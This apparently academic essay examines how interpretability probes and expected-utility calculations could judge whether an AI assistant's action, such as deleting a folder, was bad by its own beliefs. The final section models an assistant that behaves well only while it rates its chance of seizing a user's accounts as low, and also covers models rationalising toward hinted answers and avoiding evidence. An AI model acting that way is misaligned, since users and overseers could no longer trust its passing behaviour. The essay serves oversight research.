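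This labelling problem gets worse as the probe gets more accurate. If a probe always reported the truth with certainty, the best action under the decoded belief would always be the action that is actually best. Every mistake would then fail the decoded-belief test, and the recovery rate would be zero. A mistake can pass the test only when the probe's reading differs from the truth, and it should pass only if the model's belief differed from the truth in the same way.

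The labels used to fit a probe can largely determine what it decodes. On the four-room grid that Okcu and colleagues used, values fitted to the model's own moves favoured a best move 36.9% of the time, while values fitted to the best moves did so 99.2% of the time. Both sets came from the same activations, so the second figure is little evidence of what the model itself preferred.

### What would make it a belief?

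*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling a representation inside a language model belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: they roughly obey logic and the rules of probability, and don't change when someone rewords a sentence.
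- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way an agent relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe tracks truth. Testers need questions with settled answers, and on those questions many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to check online, or being believed by most Westerners. This is how the probes that Herrmann and Levinstein tested earlier could do well on plain statements but fail on negated ones. Coherence doesn't solve the problem either, since most Westerners' beliefs may be fairly coherent.

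Herrmann and Levinstein start from true beliefs for the same reason that philosophers recommend charity in interpreting a stranger's language. We can't begin to work out what the stranger thinks unless we assume they are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein leave detecting systematically false beliefs until a method works on true ones. The decoded-belief test needs false beliefs from the start, because it uses them to explain how a bad action could be optimal given what the model believes.

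The philosopher David Lewis's version of charity also attributes to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training, which suggests a partial remedy. A tester could edit a computer's log so that a folder in daily use appears untouched for three years. The assistant should then believe that nobody uses the folder, so the tester can label the case "unused" even though the folder is in use. This works for mistakes caused by misleading evidence, but not for misreadings, such as any false belief about the fully visible mazes. To label those cases correctly, a tester would already have to know what the model had misread.

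A probe can also detect a thought that the model doesn't believe. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. If we found only the concepts "kill" and "humans" in a network, we wouldn't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we found the whole proposition, we would still need to know whether the system believes it, wants it or is only supposing it. An assistant that reasons "if nobody uses this folder, I can delete it" has to represent the idea that nobody uses the folder, whether or not it believes this.

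Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are currently active, from dispositional ones, which are stored and can become active. In a neural network, he places occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the numbers set during training. An assistant might have learned in training that a certain program needs the folder every night, but not recall this when it deletes the folder. A probe of its activations would not find that belief, so the deletion would pass the decoded-belief test, although we might call a person careless for the same lapse.

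The test doesn't have to settle whether an AI has a mind. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target.

Sobotka and colleagues use a much less demanding definition in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They define an internal belief as the estimate of a hidden fact, such as the opponent's strategy, that a linear probe can decode from the activations feeding into the choice. Accuracy is their main criterion, because the rules of a game determine the truth. They don't assume that the model uses the estimate, since their experiment is meant to measure how much the model uses it.

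This definition is well suited to asking how much better a model could have played with the information inside it. But it can't be used to excuse a bad move as the result of a false belief, because a model that overlooks a clue still counts as having the correct belief if a probe can find that clue.

The decoded-belief test therefore depends most on use, because a false belief excuses an action only if the belief led to it. It also needs enough coherence for the probabilities to make sense in an expected-utility calculation. It needs little uniformity, since a probe for one fact only has to work in the situation being judged. Accuracy matters where the model knows the answer, but where the model is mistaken, an accurate probe misreads its belief.

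### Replacing and pushing activations

To test whether a model uses a representation, a tester can change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose the tester shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then chooses the newspaper, the representation was probably guiding its choice.

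The maze researchers ran a similar test on 7×7 grids, described in an appendix to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was optimal on both grids in a pair, and the model chose an optimal move on each. They then copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. If the copied activations determined the choice, the model should have switched moves.

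When Arghal and colleagues patched one layer at a time, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 runs. They tried patching the tokens for the whole grid, the tokens for only the altered cells, and the positions before and after reasoning where their probes had read the map. Patching all layers at once always changed the move, though according to the main text this worked only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action. In 144 control runs where patching should not have changed the best move, the model's move stayed the same, so patching was not simply breaking the model. They conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers.

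The success of patching all layers gives little evidence about whether the model uses the particular map that the probe decoded. Replacing every layer at every grid token comes close to showing the model the other grid. Replacing every layer at the token before the action also replaces the final layer, from which the model produces its output. The failed patches are more informative. The probe could read a map from layer 15, but swapping the activations there left the move unchanged, so the model didn't depend on that copy alone. It could have used a copy from another layer or gone back to the grid in the prompt.

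Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction their probes had learned, a method called steering. For example, they steered a model towards representing an opponent who usually plays A, then compared its play with a target, the same model's play against an opponent who does usually play A. In the games with two actions, steering brought the model's play closer to the target in about 70% of trials, against 50% expected by chance.

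With 300 trials, that result is too far from 50% to be luck, so the probe's direction has some influence on the choice. But the measure counts any movement towards the target as a success, however small. If the target were 0.90, a model that raised its probability of playing B from 0.60 to 0.61 would count. Also, the target is the model's usual play, which is often far from the best response.

In poker, steering GPT-OSS-20B towards believing that an opponent held a higher card worked only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Steering was also at chance in The Chameleon, where the researchers tried to change which secret word the model had in mind. The Chameleon result is weak evidence about whether the model acts on the decoded belief, because the researchers had no trained probe for the secret word. They instead used the model's own representations of the candidate words,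 which had been poor at identifying the secret word. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' play considerably, so beliefs in text seem to have influenced the models more than the same beliefs in activations.

### Rewriting the reasoning

The text a model writes while reasoning also strongly influences its choice. In 396 cases, Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, and made the model choose. On average, the model gave the move from the added reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move for that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. This was true whether they added the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning. The prompt still showed the agent's real position, but the model mostly followed reasoning about a different situation. Telling it to disregard the mismatched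 reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

Adding one sentence could have a similar effect. The sentence was worded as a report of a second look at the grid, and it named the model's second-choice move as correct. When the model had previously assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the named move. It still switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability had been at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the model's preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

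Edits to the activations did much less. The researchers edited a window of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far:

| Change to the activations | How often the model chose the intended move |
| --- | --- |
| Adding a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copying a few dimensions from another decision | 0% |
| Copying the entire window from another decision | 20.8% at the best layer |

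None of these experiments edited the model's decoded beliefs about the grid, so they don't show that it ignores those beliefs. The researchers chose this window because a probe could read from it how decided the model was. The direction they added was associated with a move, not with the location of a wall or a key. Similarly, the added sentence recommended a move but gave no new information about the grid. Okcu and colleagues say that the failed edits don't show that the model leaves the information unused. A more direct test would add "there is a wall to the right" and check whether the model avoids moving right but otherwise behaves as before.

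They also have some evidence about whether the model's beliefs change when its preferred move does. At many points in the reasoning, they asked the model whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 cases where the model abandoned an optimal move for a worse one, all six answers stayed right. Mistakes about these facts therefore can't explain most of the changes in the preferred move. The model may have changed its view about the route to the goal, which none of the questions covered.

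### Why a good probe can be a bad lever

*Represented but Not Used* compared two ways of changing how a model values its options. The first was to push the activations along the direction of the value probe. The second used a method that the researchers call Natural Value Transport, which learns how activations change when the options' values change naturally. In the grid, it works as follows:

1. Write two prompts that are identical except that a cell is blocked in one and free in the other.
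2. Record the difference in activations, Δh, and the difference in the decoded values of the four moves, Δv.
3. Repeat this for many cells, and fit a matrix B so that BΔv predicts Δh as closely as possible.
4. To make a move more attractive, choose the desired change in values, multiply it by B and add the result to the activations.

For the online shop, the researchers compared the activations for two products and used the difference in the average reward that each led to.

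The researchers measured how much each edit shifted the model's preference towards the option that the probe rated higher. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction by the amount that should have produced the desired change in the reading had little effect. Larger pushes along the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks. Natural Value Transport had a more consistent effect in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits that scrambled the learned relationship between values and activations reproduced this effect.

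A probe can read a belief well and still be a poor tool for changing it, as a simplified example shows. Imagine that only two activations bear on whether a folder is unused. The first is f + n, where f is +1 for an unused folder and −1 for a needed one, and n is a misleading signal, such as the word "old" in the folder's name. The second is n. A probe can recover f perfectly by subtracting the second from the first. Suppose the assistant instead adds them and acts on f + 2n.

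To push along the probe's direction, a tester would raise the first activation and lower the second by the same amount. This would change the probe's reading but not the assistant's sum, so the assistant would behave the same way. A natural change in f affects only the first activation, so it changes both the reading and the sum. An edit learned from natural changes could therefore steer the assistant even though pushing along the probe's direction would not. A failure to steer with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the fact the probe detects. The assistant in this example responds to f, though the misleading signal distorts its judgement.

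The researchers then used the value probe to pick the better option during a task and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. Results improved for all three models in both settings:

| Model | Share of grids solved | Average shopping reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

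Some of the grid results are uncertain because there were only 100 test grids, and GPT-OSS-20B solved just six more of them. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-scoring valid move, which could explain part of the gain unless they did the same in the ordinary runs. Still, the improvements show that the activations contained useful information that the models weren't fully using.

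They don't show that the models held that information as beliefs, because the tester read the value and pushed the model to act on it. Natural Value Transport may also change more than the model's estimate of value. Marking a cell as blocked changes what the model represents about the cell and which way it is inclined to move, so an edit learned from those differences might push it directly towards a move.

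### Two explanations with opposite verdicts

The model may hold the belief the probe reads but use it poorly, which would explain these results. It may instead act on a different representation that is spread across many activations, and the probe captures only part of it. Sobotka and colleagues' definition of belief makes little distinction between these explanations, because in both cases the model failed to use accurate information. That is reasonable for measuring how many points the model wasted.

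The two explanations lead to opposite verdicts in the decoded-belief test. In the example, suppose the folder is needed (f = −1) but has "old" in its name (n = 1), so the two activations are 0 and 1. The probe subtracts them and gets −1, which means "needed". The assistant adds them and gets +1, so it treats the folder as unused and deletes it.

Say that the probe's reading corresponds to a credence of 0.05 that the folder is unused, and the assistant's sum to a credence of 0.99. With the utilities from before, the deletion would be judged as follows:

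| What counts as the assistant's belief | Credence that the folder is unused | Expected utility of deleting | Best option | Belief-action gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The probe's reading | 0.05 | −94.5 | Leave it alone (0) | 94.5 |
| The sum it acts on | 0.99 | 8.9 | Delete (8.9) | 0 |

The activations and the deletion are the same in both rows. The deletion was a terrible choice for the user if the assistant's belief is the probe's reading, but it was the best choice available if the belief is the sum, in which case the assistant was only wrong about the folder.

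A weak steering effect doesn't show which row is right, because steering should have little effect whether the model holds the belief but makes little use of it or acts on something else. A strong effect would be more informative, but it would show only that the representation can influence the choice, not that the model relied on it in the decision being judged.

Other evidence favours different explanations in different experiments. In the simplest games, Llama 3.1 70B played so badly that hardly any set of beliefs could justify its choices, so poor use of information is the better explanation. On the smallest mazes, the model usually moved correctly even when its move was wrong on the decoded map, so it must have been using something more accurate than the probe's reading. For the grid and shopping tasks in *Represented but Not Used*, the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right,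 because the researchers trained the probes on correct values and the models might have acted on worse estimates of their own.

A tester could better separate the explanations by looking for other behaviour that depends on the same belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, although the two will act differently. After the assistant deletes the folder, the tester could return a copy of the assistant to the moment before the deletion and ask it instead to back up every folder that somebody needs. If the copy backs up the folder, the assistant could act on the fact that somebody needed it, which supports the probe's reading. If the copy leaves the folder out, the assistant probably believed that the folder was unused.

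The tester could combine this with an edit learned from natural differences between used and unused folders. Making a folder seem more needed should make the assistant less likely to delete it in the first task and more likely to back it up in the second. An edit that merely discouraged deletion would not affect the backup. But the new task might prompt the copy to examine the folder more carefully than the original assistant did, and the copy could then back up the folder because of something the original never noticed.

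## How do probe errors and missing information change the verdict?

Even if the assistant acts on the belief that a probe decodes, the probe's estimate of that belief's strength may be wrong, and the tester may not have decoded every belief that mattered. Either problem can reverse the verdict if the decision was close enough. The folder figures below, and any other numbers not credited to a study, are invented for illustration.

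### Readings near a threshold

If the probe reads the assistant's credence that the folder is unused as 0.95, deleting the folder fails the test with a belief-action gap of 3. The threshold for passing is 0.98, so the deletion would pass at a reading of 0.99. But if the probe is accurate only to within 0.04, a reading of 0.95 means that the assistant's credence is between 0.91 and 0.99. The true gap could then be anything from 7 to 0, so the tester can't tell whether the deletion was a serious fault or the right choice.

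An error of this size is plausible. A credence of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, and the threshold of 0.98 is odds of 49 to 1, so a probe that understates the odds by a factor of 2.6 would read 0.95 when the assistant is exactly at the threshold. Training the probe on the wrong mix of used and unused folders can easily shift its odds by more than that.

Checking a probe at this end of the scale also takes a lot of data. A tester needs about 380 cases with a reading of 0.99 to confirm with 95% confidence that such cases are true 99% of the time, give or take one percentage point. Even then, the tester has compared the readings with the facts, not with the assistant's credence.

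### Facts the tester left out

Suppose the assistant also knew of a spare copy of the folder. Deleting a needed folder would then cost the user 5, for the trouble of restoring it, instead of 100. At a credence of 0.95, deleting is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25,

against 7.5 for asking, so the fail becomes a pass. The probe could have read the assistant's belief about the folder perfectly, and the original verdict would still have been wrong.

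The assistant may only suspect that there is a spare copy. Let c be the probability it assigns to a copy existing, given that the folder is needed. Deleting is then worth 4.5 + 4.75c, which is more than 7.5 when c is above 0.63. A tester who can show that c is well above or below 0.63 doesn't need its exact value.

A second probe might put the chance of a spare copy at 0.8. That looks like enough, but c is the chance of a copy *if the folder is needed*, and two separate readings don't determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the limits on the chance that two things, X and Y, are both true:

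max{0, p(X) + p(Y) − 1} ≤ p(X and Y) ≤ min{p(X), p(Y)}.

If the folder has a 0.05 chance of being needed and a 0.8 chance of having a copy, the chance of both is between 0 and 0.05. So c, the chance that a copy exists if the folder is needed, could be anything from 0 to 1. If we assume the two facts are independent, c is 0.8 and the deletion passes. Without that assumption, the deletion is guaranteed to pass on the separate readings only if the chance of a copy is at least about 0.98.

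A missing fact can also turn a pass into a fail. If deleting a needed folder causes a loss of L, deleting is better than asking only when (1 − q)L is less than 2, the loss from the interruption. At a credence of q = 0.99, the deletion passes as long as L is below 200. If the assistant knew that the folder also held a colleague's only copy of a thesis, L might well be higher than 200.

A tester can use these break-even points to work out how much a missing fact would have to change the loss to alter the verdict. At 0.95, it would have to cut the loss from 100 to below 40, and at 0.99, it would have to double the loss to 200. The tester can then look for facts that could have effects this large, such as backups, recycle bins and instructions from the user, and ignore smaller ones.

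### Many facts at once

Decoding more facts makes it less likely that the tester has left something out, but each extra probe adds another chance of error. If ten probes are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. With fifty probes, this falls to about 8%. For all ten probes to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

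If the probes' errors are not independent, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. But a misreading matters only if it changes the verdict, and the tester can find out which readings matter by altering them one at a time and recalculating the gap.

Okcu and colleagues decoded only three facts, and every probe was right both before and after reasoning in 77% of decisions. Most of those decisions were in states that the probes had seen in training. Their results suggest how a probe with low confidence can distort the test. The table shows averages before reasoning.

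| | Every probe right | States not used to train the probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.106 | 2.788 |
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.676 | 0.700 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.514 | 0.316 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.163 | 0.384 |

The expected regret is nearly the same in both columns, but R makes up 76% of it in the first and 45% in the second. The columns cover different decisions, so the probes may not fully explain the difference. But we would expect R's share to be lower if the calculation treated the probe's uncertainty as the model's, because some regret that might have counted as a bad choice would then count as missing information.

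### Most fails can be false alarms

Say that one decision in 1,000 is truly against the principal. The test catches 90% of these, but also wrongly fails 10% of the rest. In 100,000 decisions, we would see:

| | Test fails it | Test passes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against the principal (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Not against the principal (99,900) | 9,990 | 89,910 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 fails are real, which is less than 1%. For at least half of the fails to be real, the test would have to wrongly fail at most about 0.09% of innocent decisions.

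The problem shrinks only slowly as bad decisions become more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from an agent's early steps that it will end up doing something unethical. In its example with the same error rates, 44% of alarms are real if 8% of cases are bad. At that assumed 8% rate, only 35% of the alarms from Gemma 3 27B would be real, although it missed just 14% of the unethical plans. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical plans. No model tested missed 25% or less while also having at least 70% of its alarms be real.

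A test can look far better in an experiment than in use if bad cases are more common in the experiment. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of its detector's alarms were correct, but 87% of the runs in its test set were failures. On such a set, 98% of the alarms from the illustrative test above would be correct. At realistic failure rates, most of the detector's alarms would be false, so the paper recommends setting the cut-off according to how many alarms staff can investigate.

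A fail still multiplies the odds that the decision was against the principal by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.9%. A second fail from a test with independent errors would raise it to 7.5%, a third to 42% and a fourth to 87%. Running the same probe on the same activations again adds no evidence, because the probe will repeat any mistake it made.

### When pooling decisions helps

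Averaging the readings from many similar deletions may let a tester reach a verdict that a single reading can't support. If each reading is typically off by 0.04 and the errors are unrelated, the average of 100 readings is typically off by 0.004. An average reading of 0.95 would then be clearly below 0.98.

If the tester averages the belief-action gap, probe errors in opposite directions don't cancel, because the gap can't fall below zero. Suppose the assistant's credence is always 0.98, the level at which deleting and asking are equally good, but the probe reads 0.97 half the time and 0.99 the other half. The gaps for deletion are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, although the true gap is 0. If the tester instead averages the value of deleting minus the value of asking, the errors of −1 and +1 do cancel. But good choices can then offset bad ones, as they can in the economists' condition, so this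 average is suitable only for repeats of much the same decision.

Pooling also helps less when the errors are related. If σ is the typical error of one reading and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two readings, the average of n readings has a typical error of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With σ = 0.04 and ρ = 0.25, this is 0.0203 for 100 readings and never falls below 0.02, however many the tester collects.

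In the worst case, every reading is wrong in the same way. Suppose the assistant deletes folders only when its credence is 0.99, but the probe always reads 0.03 too low. Each correct deletion then appears to have a gap of 2, and collecting thousands more makes the tester more confident in the wrong verdict.

The bias can also go the other way. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can't learn to detect a model's uncertainty if the model was confident about everything in the training data. A training set of folders that are clearly unused or clearly in use has this flaw. If the resulting probe reads 0.99 whenever the assistant merely leans towards "unused", reckless deletions will look optimal.

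### Correcting a pooled result

A tester who knows the test's error rates can correct for them. Let f be the share of decisions that fail, c the share of bad decisions that the test catches, and w the share of innocent decisions that it wrongly fails. The true share of bad decisions is

(f − w) / (c − w).

In the example with 100,000 decisions, the formula gives (0.1008 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.001, the correct answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies an equivalent formula to language models that mark other models' answers.

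But the tester has to estimate w, and small errors have a large effect. If w is 0.1 but the tester estimates 0.09, the formula gives 1.3%, 13 times too high. An estimate of 0.11 gives a negative number. Lee and colleagues show that once there are enough test cases, the precision of the result depends only on how many cases have known answers. Measuring w to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 350,000 decisions known to be innocent.

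The correction is much more practical for common faults. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model judges 30% of answers to be correct, and about 200 answers marked by people are enough to estimate the true share to within about five percentage points.

The error rates must also be those of the verdicts, not of individual probe readings, because a test won't necessarily misjudge 5% of deletions just because its probe misreads 5% of facts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies language models as judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, warns against this kind of mismatch. It also notes that when a test misses most faults, a fail rate near zero is weak evidence that faults are rare.

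Comparing fail rates between two groups of decisions may not remove the test's bias, because the bias may differ between the groups. For example, a tester might compare deletions that help the assistant finish its task sooner with deletions that don't. If the test is biased in the same way for both groups, the bias should largely cancel, and a difference in fail rates would be informative.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compares two models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference was below zero. The correction divides by c − w, which magnifies such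 errors most when the test is weak. The tester should therefore measure the error rates separately for deletions that speed up the task and those that don't.

### A verdict with three values

Instead of treating a reading as exact, the tester can work out the range of beliefs compatible with it and calculate the gap for each one. There are then three possible verdicts:

- Pass: the action is best under every compatible belief.
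- Fail: it is best under none of them.
- Undecided: it is best under some but not others.

Here "best" means that the gap is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, these are the verdicts on deleting the folder:

| Reading | Possible error | Compatible credences | Belief-action gap | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | ±0.20 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 18 to 58 | Fail |
| 0.95 | ±0.02 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 1 to 5 | Fail |
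| 0.95 | ±0.04 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0 to 7 | Undecided |
| 0.99 | ±0.04 | 0.95 to 1 | 0 to 3 | Undecided |
| 0.99 | ±0.005 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 0 | Pass |

The probe in the first row is very inaccurate, but the reading is so far below 0.98 that the action still fails. A pass is much harder to establish because deleting is best only when the credence is at least 0.98. If the probe could be off by 0.04, even a reading of 1 wouldn't be enough. When only near certainty would justify an action, a mediocre probe can show that the action was wrong by the assistant's own beliefs, but not that it was right.

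Decision theorists call an option "E-admissible" if it is best under at least one compatible belief. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. These are four of the six options:

| Option | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails | Best when the chance of heads is |
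| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | above 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | below 2/5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | between 2/5 and 2/3 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | never |

If this range were all we knew about an agent's belief, the verdict would be undecided if it chose option 1, 2 or 3, and a fail if it chose option 5. Option 2 is better than option 5 when heads is unlikely, and option 3 or 1 is better when heads is likelier, but no single option is better than option 5 throughout the range. A tester who looked only for such an option would miss this fail.

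Option 5 also has the best worst case, so choosing it would make sense for an agent whose own belief was no more precise than "between 28% and 70%". The three-way verdict assumes that the agent has a definite credence and that only the tester is unsure of it. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should choose when its own belief is a range, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so whether such an agent failed would depend on which rule the tester adopted.

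A more accurate probe narrows the range. This can turn an undecided verdict into a pass or a fail, but it can't reverse either one if the original range contained the agent's belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* counted a move as optimal if it was best on any of several likely maps. The three-way verdict is stricter because a move that is best on only some of those maps would be undecided.

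### Where the range comes from

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) describes a probe that measures the uncertainty in its readings. The probe uses a distribution of classifiers compatible with its training examples instead of a single classifier, so it gives a range of possible readings for each input.

This probe distinguishes borderline cases from cases where it has seen too few examples, which an ordinary probe can confuse. Wang and colleagues tested it on models that process images. It gave an olive a 57% chance of being a fruit, with high confidence in that figure, because whether an olive counts as a fruit is a borderline question. It gave an olive a 91% chance of being a "blicket", a made-up category, but with low confidence, because it had very few examples to learn from.

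A tester could draw many readings of the assistant's belief from such a probe and calculate the gap for each. Averaging the readings first would lose information. If the probe assigns equal probability to credences of 0.91 and 0.99, the average is 0.95, which gives a gap of 3, but the assistant's actual gap is either 7 or 0. The tester should report both values.

However, the probe's spread reflects how many relevant examples it was trained on, not whether their labels were right. If the labels are systematically wrong about what the assistant believes, a narrow range can miss the assistant's credence. The tester has to widen the range to allow for this bias, for example by using the largest disagreement between probes trained on differently labelled data.

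### How large a margin is enough?

The tester can check whether a verdict is firm without trying every compatible belief. Compare the chosen action a with an alternative b. In state s, a is better by

d(s) = u(s, a) − u(s, b),

which is negative if a is worse. Under the probe's reading q, the average advantage of a is

M = Σₛ q(s) d(s).

Let δ be the largest amount of probability that the probe may have assigned to the wrong states. For a single yes-or-no fact, this is just the possible error in the reading. Correcting the reading changes M the most if all of this probability moves from the state where a compares best with b to the one where it compares worst, or the reverse. So M can change by at most δD, where D is the largest value of d(s) minus the smallest. The tester can be sure which of the two actions is better if

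|M| > δD.

For deleting compared with asking, the payoff difference d is 10 − 8 = 2 if the folder is unused and −100 + 2 = −98 if it is needed, so the gap D between the two values is 100. If the probe's reading is a 0.95 probability that the folder is unused, M is −3 and deleting fails the test. That verdict is firm if the probe's error is below 0.03. At a reading of 0.99, M is 1 and deleting passes, but the verdict is firm only if the error is below 0.01.

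A pass requires a more accurate probe when the stakes are higher. If the loss from deleting a needed folder were 1,000, deleting would be best only at credences above 0.998, and a firm pass would require a probe error below 0.002.

The utilities may be wrong too. If each value u(s, a) could be off by up to η, the difference between two actions could be off by 2η, and the condition becomes

|M| > δD + 2η.

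With η = 1, the fail at 0.95 is firm only if the probe's error is below 0.01. The pass at 0.99 is never firm, because its margin of 1 is smaller than the possible error of 2 in the utilities. A missing fact such as the spare copy changes one of these values by 95, which is far too much to cover by increasing η. The tester has to decode the missing fact or report separate verdicts with and without it.

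With a tolerance of ε, an action passes firmly if M + ε is at least δD + 2η against every alternative. It fails firmly if some alternative beats it by more than ε + δD + 2η. An action can also fail without meeting this second condition, as option 5 does in the coin example. When there are several alternatives, the tester should therefore calculate the gap across the whole range.

Leaving close cases undecided can also reduce false alarms. Suppose this lowers the share of innocent decisions that fail the test from 10% to 0.1%, but also lowers the share of bad decisions that fail from 90% to 50%. If one decision in 1,000 is bad, a third of the decisions that fail would be bad, compared with fewer than one in 100 before.

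## What would a pass or a fail show about alignment?

Suppose the tester has decoded the assistant's beliefs and expectations perfectly, and the assistant knows what its user values. A pass then means the assistant took the action it expected to be best for the user, and a fail means it expected another action to be better. In either case, we still have to work out why it chose that action. Okcu and colleagues likewise say that their own measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of a failure.

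### Passing for another reason

An AI can do what people want without caring what they want. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes an AI that wants to make apples at a time when people also want apples. If people decided they wanted oranges instead, it would keep making apples. As long as people want apples, the AI is good enough for their purposes and would pass every test.

An assistant's good behaviour can also depend on its chances of getting away with something worse. Say that an assistant values doing its job at 5, taking over its user's accounts at 100, and getting caught trying at −50. If p is its credence that it would succeed, it prefers its job as long as

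100p − 50(1 − p) < 5,

which is true when p is below about 0.37. If the assistant puts its chances at 0.1 throughout the testing, it will do its job and pass every time. Better monitoring would lower p and produce more passes without making the assistant any more loyal.

### Convenient beliefs

Training can change a model's beliefs as well as its behaviour. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measured this with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B to answer as a historical figure such as Darwin raised its readings for that person's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough kind of character training raised them by 0.12.

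The researchers also tested "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely. This training raised the readings by 0.28 for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. The misaligned model stood by false statements 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the model that had learned to play a historical figure. A model whose beliefs and conduct shift together could do harm and still pass, because its new beliefs would justify the harm. But 0.28 is only about a quarter of the way from false to true, so a shift of this size would rarely justify an action that requires near certainty.

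A model can also reason its way to a convenient belief. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's suggested answer. The models sometimes switched to the suggested answer and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint. A probe read after the reasoning distinguished these cases from ones where the model would have given the same answer without the hint, and it did this better than GPT-5 nano did by reading the reasoning. However, a hint is somebody else's suggestion, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that models believe what they would like to be true.

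A tester could look for wishful thinking by also decoding the belief when the assistant has nothing to gain from holding it. Suppose the assistant's credence that a folder is unused is 0.6 when it is listing folders, but 0.99 when deleting the folder would finish its task. At 0.99, deleting has no belief-action gap. At 0.6, deleting is worth −34 and asking is worth 4, so the gap would be 38. The deletion passes the test because the assistant's credence was 0.99 when it acted, but the difference between the two credences suggests that the task distorted its belief.

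### Not looking

An assistant can also be ignorant because it didn't bother to check, which counts against it only if checking is one of the options. Suppose the assistant can read the folder's access log at a cost of 0.1 to the user. It believes that the log shows recent use for 90% of needed folders and 5% of unused ones. At a credence of 0.95, the best plan is to read the log, delete the folder if there is no recent use, and ask the user otherwise. This plan is worth

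0.9025 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 + 0.0475 × 8 − 0.045 × 2 − 0.1 ≈ 8.7.

The first two terms cover unused and needed folders with no recent use, and the next two cover the same two kinds with recent use. Deleting without looking is worth 4.5, so its gap is now 4.2 instead of 3. Even asking the user straight away, previously the best option, now has a gap of 1.2.

This answers only part of the objection, because the value of looking depends on the assistant's own beliefs. If its credence is 0.999, a log showing recent use would lower it only to about 0.982, and deleting would still be the best choice. Reading the log couldn't change the decision, so an assistant with unjustified certainty passes without reading it. It would fail only under the evidence-relative standard.

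A failure is more revealing when the assistant refuses free evidence. If an assistant wants the best for its user, looking at free evidence can't lower its expected utility, because it can ignore what it finds. If it avoids reading a free log that it believes might change its decision, it fails the test, and it may have preferred not to know.

### Innocent failures

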